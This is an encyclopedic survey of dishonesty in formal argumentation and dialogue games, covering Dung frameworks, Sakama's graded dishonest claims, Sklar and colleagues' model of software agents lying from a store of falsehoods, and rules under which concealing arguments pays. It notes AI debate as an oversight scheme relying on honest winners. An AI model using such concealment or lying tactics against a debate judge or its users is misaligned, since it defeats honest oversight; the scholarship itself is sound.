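# Dishonest moves in formal argumentation and dialogue games

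## Arguments, attacks and dialogue games

Formal argumentation is a field of logic and artificial intelligence that represents a dispute as a set of arguments, some of which attack others. A fixed rule then determines which arguments are accepted. Dialogue games add players, human or software, who take turns choosing which arguments to put forward. A player can be dishonest by asserting an argument she does not believe, withholding a counterargument she knows, or bluffing, which is making a move that works only if her opponent lacks or overlooks the reply that would defeat it. Researchers have tried to establish when such moves change who wins, which rules remove the advantage of making them, and when an opponent can detect them.

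The philosopher Charles Hamblin began the formal study of persuasion dialogues around 1970, and researchers on legal reasoning, tutoring software and systems of interacting programs later took it up. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) describes a language model that debates under the rules of a formal dialogue game. Honesty also matters for AI debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems in which two of them argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge. The proposal relies on the honest side winning.

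### Frameworks and labels

Most of this work starts from Dung's (1995) definition of an argumentation framework in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. A framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" is a set of ordered pairs drawn from AR. The pair (X, Y) means that X attacks Y. The framework contains no other information about an argument, such as its premises, wording or plausibility.

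Take a burglary trial with three arguments:

- C, the charge: the accused broke in, because he had a motive and nothing places him elsewhere.
- A, the alibi: he was elsewhere, because a friend says he spent the evening at her flat.
- R, the reply to the alibi: the friend's word is worthless, because she was on a night train at the time.

A attacks C, and R attacks A. To judge the dispute, each argument gets one of three labels. An argument is *in* (accepted) exactly when all its attackers are out. It is *out* (rejected) exactly when at least one of its attackers is in. In every other case it is *undecided*. Some frameworks allow several labellings that obey these conditions, and the grounded labelling is the one that puts the fewest arguments in. Every framework has exactly one, and for the trial it takes three steps to find:

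1. Nothing attacks R, so R is in.
2. R is in and attacks A, so A is out.
3. The only attacker of C is A, which is out, so C is in.

Dung's construction gives the same answer using a function F. For any set S of arguments, F(S) contains every argument that S defends. S defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. Applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set, gives F(∅) = {R}, then F({R}) = {R, C}, then F({R, C}) = {R, C}. The last step changes nothing, so {R, C} is the grounded extension, the set of arguments that are in.

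The process can also stall at the start. Dung uses a stock example about Richard Nixon, who was both a Republican and a Quaker. One argument says that he was not a pacifist because he was a Republican, and the other that he was a pacifist because he was a Quaker. Each attacks the other, so neither is free of attackers and both stay undecided. An unattacked third argument that attacked only one of them would break the tie. Other rules, such as Dung's preferred semantics, are less cautious than grounded semantics. Preferred semantics selects the largest sets of arguments that contain no internal attack and defend themselves. Here there are two such sets, one for each view of Nixon. In *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion*, Caminada describes a labelling that obeys the three conditions as a reasonable position to take, and says that the grounded rule accepts only what every reasonable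 position accepts.

All of these labels depend on which arguments are on the table. The trial shows how much:

| Arguments on the table | Charge | Alibi | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | in | – | – |
| C, A | out | in | – |
| C, A, R | in | out | in |

The verdict on the charge flips with each addition, although nobody has said anything false or revised an earlier statement. This cannot happen in classical logic, where a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. Withholding information in classical logic leaves the listener with too few conclusions, while in formal argumentation it can lead the listener to wrong ones. Caminada's *Truth, Lies and Bullshit* gives the example of a person who hears that Tweety is a bird, but not that Tweety is a penguin, and concludes that Tweety flies.

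### Players, moves and commitments

A dialogue game adds speakers to an argumentation framework. Prakken's *Models of Persuasion Dialogue* sets out the parts such a game needs. A protocol determines which moves are legal at each point, whose turn it is and when the dialogue ends. Effect rules determine how each move affects the players' commitments, and outcome rules determine who wins. Advice on how to play well belongs to the players' strategies, which are not part of the game.

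The usual moves are claiming something, asking why, giving reasons, conceding and retracting. Each player's commitments are a public record of what that player has declared. A claim or a concession adds to the record, a retraction removes something from it, and asking why doesn't change it. In Prakken's running example, Paul claims that his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga grants that it has an airbag but objects that newspapers have reported airbags expanding without cause. Paul grants that the newspapers say so but replies that they are unreliable on technical matters. Olga then objects that the car has a high top speed, and Paul retracts his claim that the car is safe. He is still committed to the car having an airbag, to the newspapers having reported the problem, and to newspapers being unreliable on technical matters.

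Prakken assumes no relation between a player's commitments and her beliefs, and in many protocols the legality of a move does not depend on beliefs. Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud instead built a protocol in which each player must keep to an "assertion attitude". A "confident" player may assert anything she can construct an argument for, while a "thoughtful" one may assert only what survives the counterarguments she can construct from her own beliefs and both players' commitments. Such rules make insincere assertion illegal, but no referee could enforce them without knowing what the players believe.

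Prakken shows with an example that they also have an odd side effect. Suppose White believes q and "if q then p", while Black believes that q is false. White claims p. Black has an argument against q but none against p, and the protocol lets her use White's claim as a reason for p, so she must concede. White wins merely by asserting p, though p would not stand if both players' beliefs were considered together. Prakken's own protocol leaves beliefs out and gives the players far more freedom. He acknowledges that dialogues can then run much longer, that "the participants can lie", and that a player can delay defeat by continuing to attack.

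### Persuading the opponent and winning on the record

Most of the games in which dishonesty matters are persuasion dialogues. The term comes from Douglas Walton, who with Erik Krabbe defined them as dialogues whose goal is to resolve a conflict between points of view. A point of view on a proposition can be positive, negative or doubtful, and they consider the conflict resolved when everyone shares the same one. Negotiation instead settles a conflict of interests by a deal, while participants in an inquiry seek knowledge together. In Prakken's version, a two-player persuasion dialogue is zero-sum, meaning one side's win is the other's loss.

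Prakken then distinguishes two ways of deciding the winner. In *pure persuasion*, only the players' commitments count. The proponent wins when every party is committed to the claim, and the opponent wins when nobody is. In *conflict resolution*, something else can decide the outcome, typically a third party. For example, a court can convict a suspect who maintains his innocence to the end.

Work on dishonesty also differs over whether success depends on the opponent's own framework or on the public record, and this changes what a dishonest player is trying to do. Takahashi and Yokohama, in *On a Formal Treatment of Deception in Argumentative Dialogues*, count persuasion as successful if the dialogue finishes and the claim is accepted under the *opponent's own* framework. Governatori, Maher and Olivieri (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation*, use the public record. Their players take turns adding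 arguments to a common pool, and each addition must change the label of the disputed claim in the speaker's favour. A player who cannot do this on his turn loses. In one version, one player must establish the claim and the other must establish its opposite. In the other version, the opponent only needs to keep the claim from being accepted, as the defence does in a criminal trial.

A player can win on the record without persuading anyone. Suppose the prosecutor in the burglary trial knows about the night train but cannot mention it without exposing an informant. The record then contains only the charge and the alibi, so the charge is out and the defence wins, even though the prosecutor remains certain that the accused is guilty.

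The result is much tidier when neither side has anything private. Caminada describes a discussion game in which the proponent must show that an argument *has to be* the case, while the opponent need only suggest that an attacker *can be* the case. On the full trial record, the proponent says that the charge has to be the case, and the opponent answers that the alibi can be the case. The proponent replies that the friend's absence has to be the case. Nothing attacks that argument, so the opponent must concede it, withdraw the alibi and concede the charge. If the proponent had started by defending the alibi, the opponent would have raised the night train and the proponent would have had no reply.

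Caminada proves that if the proponent wins even one such discussion, the argument is labelled in under the grounded labelling, and that whenever an argument is labelled in, the proponent has a strategy that wins against every opponent. In *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue*, Caminada and Podlaszewski prove a related result for their own game: an argument is in the grounded extension exactly when the proponent can persuade a maximally sceptical opponent. So in Caminada's game, no proponent can get a rejected argument accepted. But his theorem assumes that both players share a single framework. He notes that when each player has private arguments, the rules must meet further requirements, because the players learn from each other during the discussion.

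### Private knowledge and belief

Governatori and colleagues model the private case by splitting the arguments into a common set and a private set for each player. Playing an argument moves it from the player's private set to the common set. They call the framework of all the arguments the omniscient framework, and no player sees it.

Disclosing information can hurt the person who discloses it. In one of their examples, a prosecutor cites an ID card found near the scene of a murder, and the accused says it had been stolen. When pressed, he adds that he was at facility A at the time. The prosecutor replies that nobody can enter facility A without an ID card, which contradicts his claim that the card was stolen. She could not have made this argument until he said where he was.

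Private sets can also be used to define belief. Takahashi and Yokohama take a player's beliefs to be the arguments labelled "in" by the grounded labelling of her own framework. A defence lawyer who knows only the charge and the alibi therefore believes the alibi and asserts it honestly. Once she learns of the night train, the alibi is labelled "out" in her framework, and repeating it would be dishonest.

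Learning more arguments can move a player away from the conclusion they would reach if they knew them all. Caminada imagines three people discussing a bank. Alex has one argument, that the bank is near bankruptcy because of its mortgage-backed securities. Charles has that argument and another, that the state will save the bank because the finance minister promised to. Bob has both, and he also knows that the state cannot afford a rescue. Alex and Bob believe that the bank is failing, and Charles does not. Caminada still counts Charles as better informed than Alex, though he admits that this is controversial.

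The definition also has a loophole. Takahashi and Yokohama describe deception as giving an argument while hiding one that attacks it, but their formal test checks only whether the argument is "in" for the speaker. In their example, Alice urges Bob to join a professor's laboratory because the professor is generous, but doesn't mention that he is also strict, which she knows Bob dislikes. If she has a good answer to that objection, such as that the professor can help Bob's career, her argument is "in" and the move counts as honest even though she hid his strictness.

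Truth, belief, acceptance and winning are easy to confuse. Whether a conclusion is *true* is a fact about the world, which no label records. Even the omniscient framework gives only the status of the available arguments. A player *believes* an argument if her own framework labels it *in*. It is *accepted* under the rules if the public framework labels it *in*. Who *wins* depends on the outcome rule, which may use the public labels, the opponent's beliefs or the commitments.

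The outcome of a dialogue, the truth, the speaker's belief and the status of the claim on the public record need not match, even in a single trial. Suppose the accused is innocent, but the prosecutor privately knows of the night train and sincerely believes the charge. She never mentions the train, so the charge is out on the public record. The accused, worn down, concedes anyway. Under the rules of pure persuasion, the prosecutor has won, even though the charge is false and out on the public record.

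### Three kinds of dishonesty

Caminada distinguishes three ways of being dishonest. A speaker *lies* when she says p while knowing that p is false. She *bullshits*, a term Caminada takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, when she says p without knowing whether p is true. She *conceals* when she shares only some of her arguments, leading the hearer to a conclusion she rejects. Bob would do this if he told Alex about the minister's promise but not about the state's finances. Caminada calls this third kind "deception", but "concealment" is clearer because lies also deceive.

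Caminada, in *Truth, Lies and BS*, restates lying, bullshitting and concealment in terms of the speaker's arguments. The liar contradicts the labels in her own framework, and the bullshitter speaks from very few of the relevant arguments she could have had. The concealer need not say anything false. Lying also has finer grades. Sakama (2013), in *Debate Games in Logic Programming*, shows what can lead a player to lie. In his example, a prosecutor has an eyewitness, and the defence objects that it was dark. The prosecutor has no honest reply left and would lose, so he says the witness saw the suspect by the light of the victim's apartment, although he knows the light was broken.

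### Strategies and hard problems

Whether a dishonest move benefits a player depends on how the others act, and game theory has two standard concepts for analysing this. A *dominant strategy* does at least as well for a player as any alternative, whatever the others do. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only her own. A player can be honest without predicting what the others will do if honesty is dominant, but if it is only part of an equilibrium, she may do better by being dishonest once another player changes strategy.

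A move that would help a player may also be too hard to find. Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in time bounded by a polynomial in the input size, even if finding one takes far longer. Under the grounded rule, a player in the game of Governatori and colleagues faces such a problem when he must decide whether some selection of his private arguments would give the label he wants. With 30 private arguments there are over a billion selections, though each is easy to check. *PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it contains all of NP. Its typical problems alternate between "there is" and "for every", as when a player asks whether there is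 a move such that, for every reply, there is another move that still leads to a win.

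## Asserting arguments the speaker does not believe

The simplest way to deal with insincere assertion is to forbid it. Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003), in *Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues*, do this for software agents with assertion attitudes, which vary in strictness. Even the strict ones allow one agent to mislead another.

### Confident, careful and thoughtful speakers

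An agent in this system has beliefs, possibly inconsistent, sorted into layers from most to least firmly held. An argument for a statement is a minimal consistent set of beliefs that proves it, and is only as strong as its least firmly held premise. One argument undercuts another if its conclusion denies one of the other's premises. The attack fails if the attacked argument is stronger.

A *confident* agent may assert any statement it has an argument for. A *careful* agent must also have no stronger argument for the opposite, and a *thoughtful* agent needs an argument that survives the counterarguments.

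A confident agent can therefore assert anything that a careful or thoughtful one can. The burglary trial shows that a careful agent and a thoughtful agent with identical beliefs could assert opposite conclusions, even though each obeys a rule of sincerity. Suppose both know all three arguments, and trust the night train more than the friend's testimony and the testimony more than the motive. The careful agent compares only the arguments for and against the break-in. Because the testimony outweighs the motive, it may say that the accused is innocent but not that he is guilty. The thoughtful agent also considers that the night train defeats the testimony, so it may say only that he is guilty.

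Matching attitudes govern what an agent accepts. A credulous agent accepts any claim that comes with an argument, a cautious one accepts a claim unless it has a stronger argument for the opposite, and a sceptical one accepts only what is acceptable given everything it knows. Parsons and colleagues say that one agent *misleads* another when it convinces the other of something it would not accept itself. This can happen only if an agent's standard for asserting claims is looser than, or different from, its standard for accepting them. An agent that is confident as a speaker but sceptical as a listener could assert the alibi even though it would reject it from anyone else. An agent that is both thoughtful and sceptical cannot mislead, and neither can one that is both careful and cautious, because each applies the same test to what it asserts and what it accepts. A credulous agent cannot mislead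 anyone either, because it would accept anything it is able to assert.

These results are about agents that keep to their attitudes. Parsons and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could still lie if it had a strong enough reason, or be honestly mistaken.

Honest mistakes can survive even between two agents of the strictest type. A companion paper, *On the Outcomes of Formal Inter-agent Dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2003), proves this with a small example, which we can illustrate with a café. The first agent believes that it is Tuesday, that the café opens on Tuesdays, and that the cook is away. The second knows only that the café stays shut when the cook is away. The first asserts that the café is open and gives its reason, and the second has no counterargument and accepts. Together they have the beliefs needed for a stronger argument that the café is shut, but neither can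 build it alone, and the first agent has no reason to mention the cook during the dialogue.

The order of assertions can also matter. In another of their examples, an agent can support its claim with either of two lines of argument. Its opponent accepts the claim if the agent starts with one line, but starting with the other gives the opponent a premise it can use to attack both, so the line that would have worked fails. A speaker can therefore gain by choosing what to say first, without asserting anything she doubts.

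Parsons and colleagues point out that a designer who wants agents with rhetorical skill will want tactics to matter, while one who thinks of a dialogue as something like an auction will want the result to depend only on what the participants know. They prove that the order of assertions stops mattering exactly when the agents end up accepting just what their pooled knowledge supports. For that to happen, the agents must assert every relevant premise, and Parsons and colleagues see no systematic way to identify those premises in advance.

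### Debate games

*Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games* (Sakama, 2012) gives each player her own argumentation framework and lets players use false or inaccurate arguments as a tactic. Sakama's 2013 version builds the arguments from rules, which makes it possible to identify exactly where a dishonest argument departs from what the player believes.

A rule such as `p ← q, not r` means that p holds if q holds and nothing shows that r does. Here "not r" is a default assumption made by the player, whereas ¬r states that r is false. A rule with nothing to the right of the arrow is a fact.

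A player's beliefs are the answer sets of her rules. To test whether a guessed set of statements is an answer set, we delete every rule that has a default assumption "not r" for some r in the set, then remove the default assumptions from the remaining rules. The guess is an answer set if it contains exactly the statements that follow from the resulting rules. For example, {p} is an answer set of the single rule `p ← not q`, because q is not in {p}, so the rule stays, loses its assumption and yields p. Some sets of rules have several answer sets, and some have none.

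An argument is a chain of rules in which every premise must have support unless it is a default assumption. This exception allows a dishonest player who knows that r is true to build an argument on "not r", because the definition of an argument does not require the assumption to be consistent with her other beliefs.

One argument can attack another in two ways. An *undercut* establishes r when the other argument assumes "not r". A *rebuttal* establishes the opposite of something the other argument concludes, but it fails if that argument undercuts it.

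Each player keeps her own rules in a set P and the rules her opponent has introduced in a separate set O. When the opponent makes an argument, she adds its rules to O. She then deletes from P any rule the argument undercuts, unless she has an argument that successfully attacks the opponent's. In Sakama's example, a player holds `p ← not q`, `¬t ← not s` and the fact r. Her opponent argues `q ← not r`, which would undercut the first rule, but she keeps the rule because she can attack his argument with r. When he then states s as a fact, she cannot attack it, so she deletes the second rule.

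The first player opens the debate with any argument she can build from her own rules. After that, each counter-claim has the form "your argument is out, because this one is in", and the new argument must successfully attack the one before it. Players may use their own rules and those their opponent has supplied. A player who cannot make a counter-claim loses.

### The prosecutor and the broken light

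In Sakama's example of a court case, the prosecutor first argues that the suspect is guilty because he had a motive. The defence rebuts this by arguing that the suspect is not guilty because there is no evidence. The lack of evidence is a default assumption, which the prosecutor undercuts by producing an eyewitness. The prosecutor's new argument also relies on a default assumption, that nothing discredits the witness.

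The defence did not know there was a witness until the prosecutor mentioned one. It does know that it was dark, and it has a rule that a witness is not credible if it was dark, so it uses the prosecutor's premise to undercut the testimony. This also saves it from having to revise its beliefs, because without a reply to the eyewitness it would have had to delete the rule that there is no guilt without evidence.

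An honest prosecutor would lose at this point. But this one also has the rule `¬dark ← light, not broken`, which means that it was not dark if there was a light and nothing shows that the light was broken. He knows that the victim's apartment had a light and that the light was broken. If he leaves out that it was broken, he can use the rule to argue that it was not dark. He tells the court that the witness saw the suspect by the light of the apartment.

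Only the prosecutor knows that the light was broken, the one fact that would undercut this argument, so the defence cannot show what is wrong with it. Under Sakama's definitions, however, the defence can still rebut the argument by stating that it was dark, which contradicts the prosecutor's conclusion. The prosecutor could answer only by bringing up the light again. The defence therefore has the last word if players may not repeat arguments, and otherwise the exchange never ends. The dishonest claim saves the prosecutor from immediate defeat but does not win him the dispute.

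### Five grades of claim

Sakama grades claims by comparing the argument a player puts forward with her answer sets. The table shows his example program for each grade, with one correction. In the first four rows the player claims "p, because not q", and in the last she claims "p, because not ¬p".

| Grade | The player's rules | Answer sets | How the claim relates to her beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
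| Credible | `p ← not q` | {p} | She believes p, for the reason she gives |
| Misleading | `p ← not q`, `p ← q`, `q ←` | {p, q} | She believes p, for a different reason |
| Incredible | `p ← not q`, `q ← not p` | {p} and {q} | p holds in one answer set but not the other |
| Incorrect | `p ← not q`, `q ←` | {q} | She does not believe p, but p is consistent with her beliefs |
| False | `p ← not ¬p`, `¬p ←` | {¬p} | She believes that p is false |

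(The program that Sakama prints for the last grade yields both p and ¬p, so it has no consistent answer set. The one in the table fits his definition.)

"Incredible" here is a technical term meaning that the player's rules support the conclusion in some answer sets but not in others, rather than that the claim is hard to believe. For example, a player who knows only that Nixon was a Republican and a Quaker can consistently conclude either that he was a pacifist or that he was not. She argues dishonestly by presenting one of these conclusions as settled.

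"Misleading" is also narrower than in everyday speech, and it differs from what Parsons and colleagues mean by misleading another agent. Suppose Tom says that he will be at a party because his ex-wife won't be. He believes that he will be there, but he doesn't believe the reason he gives, since he knows that she is coming and he would go either way.

A player is honest in a debate if every claim she makes is credible. The other four grades are dishonest, but only a false claim is a lie in the strict sense of asserting a conclusion that the speaker believes to be false. Incredible and incorrect claims are closer to what Caminada calls bullshit, since the player has no settled view on whether the conclusion is true. The match is loose for incorrect claims, because the player knows that the reason she gives is bad. The grades apply only to arguments that a player puts forward, so a player who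 makes only credible claims is honest by this definition, whatever arguments she withholds.

The full definitions also depend on what the opponent has said. A claim is credible if its conclusions hold in every answer set of the player's own rules combined with *some* selection of the opponent's rules, as long as the combination is consistent and the reason given holds up. A claim is false only if it contradicts the player's beliefs under *every* consistent selection, including the one with none of the opponent's rules. The test is lenient because a player may count whichever of her opponent's statements suit her.

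By this test the prosecutor's claim about the light is incorrect rather than false. He knows that the light was broken, so no answer set contains the conclusion that it was not dark. But his own rules don't imply that it was dark. Only the defence has said so, and he is free to disregard that claim. Most people would reasonably call his statement a lie, since it implies that the light worked. But the formal grade depends on the conclusion, and he has no firm belief about whether it was dark.

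### When dishonest claims are possible

The first of two general results that Sakama proves is that every claim is credible in a debate between two players whose own rules contain no default assumptions. Without defaults, a player's arguments contain no assumption that she could know to have failed, so the claims she can argue for are the same as the claims she believes.

Both players have to meet this condition. Suppose one player has only the fact q, and the other introduces the rule `p ← not q`. The first player can use this rule to claim p, although she knows that its assumption is false. She has then made an incorrect claim even though her own beliefs contain no defaults.

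The result holds because players in these games cannot make anything up, so it does not show that people who reason strictly are more honest. Every argument must come from rules that a player already holds or has heard from her opponent, so she can be dishonest only by applying a rule while ignoring an exception to it. The prosecutor can misuse the fact that there was a light, but he could not invent a second eyewitness. *Abduction in Argumentation Frameworks and its Use in Debate Games* (Sakama, 2013) also gives players abduction, which means reasoning backwards from a conclusion to conditions that would support it. Players can use it to find counter-claims, including dishonest ones.

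### Knowing more than the opponent

The second result is that an honest player wins if her rules include all of her opponent's and at least one more. Sakama takes this to mean that a player with more information has no reason to be dishonest. The theorem holds even if the opponent is dishonest, so dishonesty doesn't help him either.

The reasoning is easiest to follow when the better-informed player's rules have a single answer set. She opens with something she believes. Any argument her opponent can build against it uses rules that she has too. Since that argument's conclusion conflicts with her beliefs, the argument must depend on a default assumption she knows to be false. She can therefore answer it by naming an exception she believes. If the defence had known everything the prosecutor knew, it could have answered that the light was broken.

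Sakama states the result for the better-informed player whether she speaks first or second, but it needs a qualification when she speaks second. If her opponent opens with a fact that both of them believe, she may have no counter-claim. A player without a counter-claim loses, so the less informed player wins.

The more serious limitation is that the theorem requires one player to know everything the other knows. In most disputes each side knows something that the other doesn't. In the court case, only the prosecutor knows at the start about the witness and the broken light, and only the defence knows that it was dark. The theorem doesn't cover such debates, and in this one the prosecutor loses if he is honest but can stay in the game if he is dishonest. The condition also fails if the other player knows a single extra fact, even an irrelevant one, although an irrelevant fact would be unlikely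 to change the result. To rely on the theorem, a player would have to know that her opponent had no private information, which she can rarely find out before the debate.

Even where the theorem applies, the honest winner may be wrong, because the theorem guarantees victory to the player with more information, who may still not know enough to be right. In Caminada's bank example, Charles knows everything that Alex knows and more. If Alex argues that the bank is failing, Charles can honestly cite the minister's promise of a rescue and win. Bob knows why the promise is worthless, but he is not in the debate. The definitions also do not require a player's beliefs to be true, so Charles would still win if he had only dreamt of the promise and mistaken the dream for a memory.

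### Which dishonest claim to make

On Sakama's account, a player has a reason to be dishonest only when she cannot build an honest counter-claim. He recommends that she prefer credible claims, then incredible ones, then incorrect ones, and use false claims last. An incredible claim is preferable to an incorrect one because at least one consistent reading of the player's rules supports it. An incorrect claim is preferable to a false one because its conclusion is consistent with what she believes.

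Misleading claims do not appear in the order. Sakama considers them useless for winning, because a player who can make one can instead make a credible claim with the same conclusion.

That argument leaves out what a credible claim may reveal to the opponent. Tom, who would go to the party whether or not his ex-wife was there, could honestly say that he will be there because she will. But suppose the friend he is arguing with knows of a court order that keeps him away from any party she attends. Tom's honest reason then gives the friend the premise needed to argue that he can't go. If Tom says instead that she won't be there, he supports the same conclusion without supplying that premise. The accused in the example by Governatori and colleagues had the same problem when he revealed that he had been at facility A. A misleading claim can be useful whenever the opponent could use the true reason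 against the speaker.

The rest of the order has a similar weakness if it is meant as advice on winning. It ranks claims by how far they stray from the player's beliefs, but the next move depends on whether the opponent has a counterargument, which depends on what the opponent knows. A false claim that the opponent cannot attack serves the player better than an incredible one that he can. The order makes more sense for a player who dislikes straying from her beliefs or worries about being caught, a danger Sakama also discusses in the 2012 version.

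### Where the falsehoods come from

Players in Sakama's games misuse rules they already have. Two earlier models let the speaker get her falsehoods from elsewhere.

Aubry and Risch, in *Managing Deceitful Arguments with X-Logics*, connect lying to wishful thinking. Their agent refuses to admit certain "forbidden" statements unless they are already part of her knowledge. When she answers an opponent, she may use her knowledge and may also deny forbidden statements. Her answer is a lie if it contains nothing superfluous and contradicts her knowledge. This definition is broader than the usual one, since the contradiction can be anywhere in the reasons she gives.

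Aubry and Risch illustrate this with a salesman who wants to sell a particular brand of scooter. He argues that one would get the client past traffic jams, and the client replies that any scooter would do that. The salesman knows she is right, so he has no reply if he can only use what he knows. Aubry and Risch call his opening argument "diluted" and consider it a mild form of cheating in itself, because it mentions the brand although the brand makes no difference. In a second version, the statement that other brands also get past traffic jams is on the salesman's forbidden list. He can then deny it, which gives him a counterargument.

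From this definition they derive a condition for lying. An agent whose knowledge implies none of her forbidden statements cannot lie. It follows that an agent who knows nothing cannot lie, and neither can one who forbids herself only contradictions. If two agents deny a statement that is forbidden to both, and only one knows it to be true, only that one is lying. Like Sakama's result about default assumptions, the condition identifies the one thing without which its model produces no dishonesty, though that thing differs between the two models. An agent can also lie about a question on which she has no opinion, so her lie does not show that she believes the opposite.

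*When is it okay to lie?*, by Sklar, Parsons and Davies, removes the restrictions altogether. It starts from the assertion attitudes of Parsons and colleagues, and observes that sincerity rules exclude some behaviour most people find acceptable. A teacher may deliberately give a wrong answer so that a student has to explain why it is wrong. A car buyer may understate what she is willing to pay, or hide her weakness for small red sports cars, to keep the seller from exploiting this information.

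Sklar and colleagues give the speaker a separate store of falsehoods, J, which she doesn't believe but can use to justify a lie. She may assert a lie when her real beliefs, together with what the other agent has said, support the opposite, and the same material with J added supports the lie. If the hearer challenges her, she answers from J as though it contained her beliefs. In the crudest case, J contains only the lie itself, and she just insists on it. Sklar and colleagues considered adding a special move for lying but rejected the idea because the name of a move is part of the message, so a speaker who used it would announce that she was lying.

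They distinguish a *direct lie*, where the speaker has a stronger argument for the opposite of what she asserts, from an *indirect lie*, where she supports a statement with a premise she disbelieves. Sakama's prosecutor would be telling an indirect lie, because his argument relies on the premise that the light was working. Tom would be too, although he believes his conclusion.

A speaker who draws on a store of invented premises has far more freedom than one who ignores an exception, but she has to keep what she says consistent. Each challenge may force her to assert more of J, and each assertion becomes a public commitment that can conflict with truths she wants to use later. If she tells different lies to different people, she needs a separate J for each of them, and they may find her out if they compare what she told them. Sklar and colleagues suggest treating each lie as having a lifetime,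 which ends when the speaker retracts it, as the teacher does when she tells the student after the lesson that he was right.

They also say that finding premises that would justify a lie is generally no harder than finding an acceptable argument for something true, and may be much easier in the short run. They leave open whether the lie is worth its later consequences, and their model has no payoffs or winning condition from which to work this out.

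## Hiding arguments, and rules under which honesty pays

Whether a speaker gains by lying or leaving something out depends on what she wants and on how her statements affect the verdict. Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, added both factors to Dung's frameworks using mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people have no reason to misreport what they know or want. Pan, Larson and Rahwan, in *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*, compare the judge of a dispute to an auctioneer, who turns bids into a sale, or an electoral office, which turns votes into a result. Rahwan and Larson (2009) describe the aim as designing rules that "promote good argumentative behaviour".

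In argumentation mechanism design, each player has a set of arguments she can put forward, and these sets may overlap. All players submit arguments once, at the same time. The judge pools the submissions and accepts their grounded extension. The ideal verdict is the one that follows from all the players' arguments taken together. The judge reaches it if everyone discloses everything, so the designer asks whether full disclosure is a dominant strategy for each player. If it is, the rules are strategy-proof.

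Whether honesty pays depends on what the players want. Rahwan and Larson first assumed that each player wants as many of her own arguments accepted as possible, like a politician who loses face whenever one of his arguments fails. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, consider this rare in practice. They instead give each player a focal argument. She wins if the judge accepts it and loses otherwise, and her other arguments matter to her only if they help get it accepted.

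### A chain of four arguments

Rahwan and colleagues need only three players and four arguments to show that the grounded rule is not strategy-proof. Argument 1 attacks 2, 2 attacks 3, and 3 attacks 4. One player has arguments 1 and 4 and wants 4 accepted. The other two have one argument each, 2 and 3, and want it accepted. Their example is abstract, but an insurance claim can have the same structure:

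- Argument 4, from the householder: the insurer should pay, because a pipe burst.
- Argument 3, from the insurer: the policy does not cover the damage, because the householder had neglected an old pipe.
- Argument 2, from the plumber: the pipe was not old, because he had replaced it the month before.
- Argument 1, also from the householder: the plumber cannot have replaced it, because she was abroad that month with the only key.

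| Argument | Who has it | Label if everyone discloses everything | Label if the householder hides argument 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the key) | householder | in | – |
| 2 (the new pipe) | plumber | out | in |
| 3 (neglect) | insurer | in | out |
| 4 (the claim) | householder | out | in |

When all four arguments are stated, nothing attacks 1, so 1 is in and 2 is out. No remaining argument defeats 3, so 3 is in, 4 is out, and the insurer wins. If the householder doesn't mention the key, the plumber's argument stands and defeats the insurer's, and she wins without having made anything up.

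Hiding argument 1 carries no risk for her. If the insurer does not submit argument 3, she wins whether or not she mentions the key. If the insurer submits it and the plumber says nothing, she loses either way. If the insurer submits it and the plumber speaks, her silence helps her.

Changing the procedure would not solve the problem as long as the judge wants the grounded verdict on all the arguments the players have. A householder who had the only key can behave exactly like one who knows nothing about it, and the judge would have to find in favour of the ignorant one. Rahwan and Larson rely on a general theorem to this effect, the revelation principle. If a procedure with any number of rounds leads self-interested players to the desired verdict, then so does one in which they report everything truthfully at once. Preferred semantics would not help here either because, as Pan and colleagues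 point out, it gives the same verdict as grounded semantics whenever no chain of attacks leads back to its starting point.

### When full disclosure is the best choice

Rahwan and colleagues state exactly when the grounded rule is strategy-proof for players who can hide arguments but not invent them. Let K be the set of arguments a player has, f her focal argument, and O whatever the other players submit. Let GE(X) be the grounded extension of a set of arguments X. The rule is strategy-proof if and only if, for every player, every O and every subset S of K:

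f ∉ GE(K ∪ O) implies f ∉ GE((K \ S) ∪ O)

Under this condition, a player who loses after disclosing everything would also have lost after hiding any part of it. The householder's case violates the condition for S = {1}.

The condition is exact because it does little more than restate the definition of strategy-proofness for players with focal arguments. To check it, a designer would have to consider every set of arguments that a player might hide and every submission that the others might make. Rahwan and colleagues concede that the condition is difficult to apply and offer a simpler one that depends only on which arguments attack which.

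One argument *indirectly attacks* another if a chain with an odd number of attacks leads from the first to the second, and *indirectly defends* it if the number is even. In the insurance claim, three attacks lead from argument 1 to argument 4, so the householder's argument about the key indirectly attacks her own claim. Rahwan and colleagues prove that the grounded rule is strategy-proof if no player has an argument that attacks her own focal argument directly or indirectly, even through other players' arguments.

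The proof uses a lemma about adding an argument to a framework. If an argument f is in, and the new argument does not attack f directly or indirectly, then f stays in. Suppose f did not stay in. Then some attacker of f would no longer be out. This attacker is either the new argument or an old one whose defeater, a defender of f, is no longer in. In the second case, the same reasoning applies to the defender, and we can repeat it until we reach the new argument. Each lost defender is two attacks further from f, and the new argument is one attack beyond the last of them. The chain therefore has an odd number of attacks, so the new argument attacks f directly or indirectly, which contradicts the assumption.

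Suppose a player first submits only her focal argument, then adds her other arguments one at a time. None of them attacks the focal argument, so adding one may turn a loss into a win but cannot turn a win into a loss. Because she can add them in any order, submitting everything does at least as well as submitting any smaller selection that includes the focal argument. Leaving out the focal argument guarantees a loss. All of this holds whatever the other players submit.

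The burglary trial meets the condition if the prosecutor has the charge and the night train, and the defence has only the alibi. The night train defends the charge by attacking the alibi, which attacks the charge, so mentioning it can only help the prosecutor. But if the defence also knows about the train, it has an argument that attacks its own alibi. It then does better not to mention the train, in case the prosecutor doesn't know about it.

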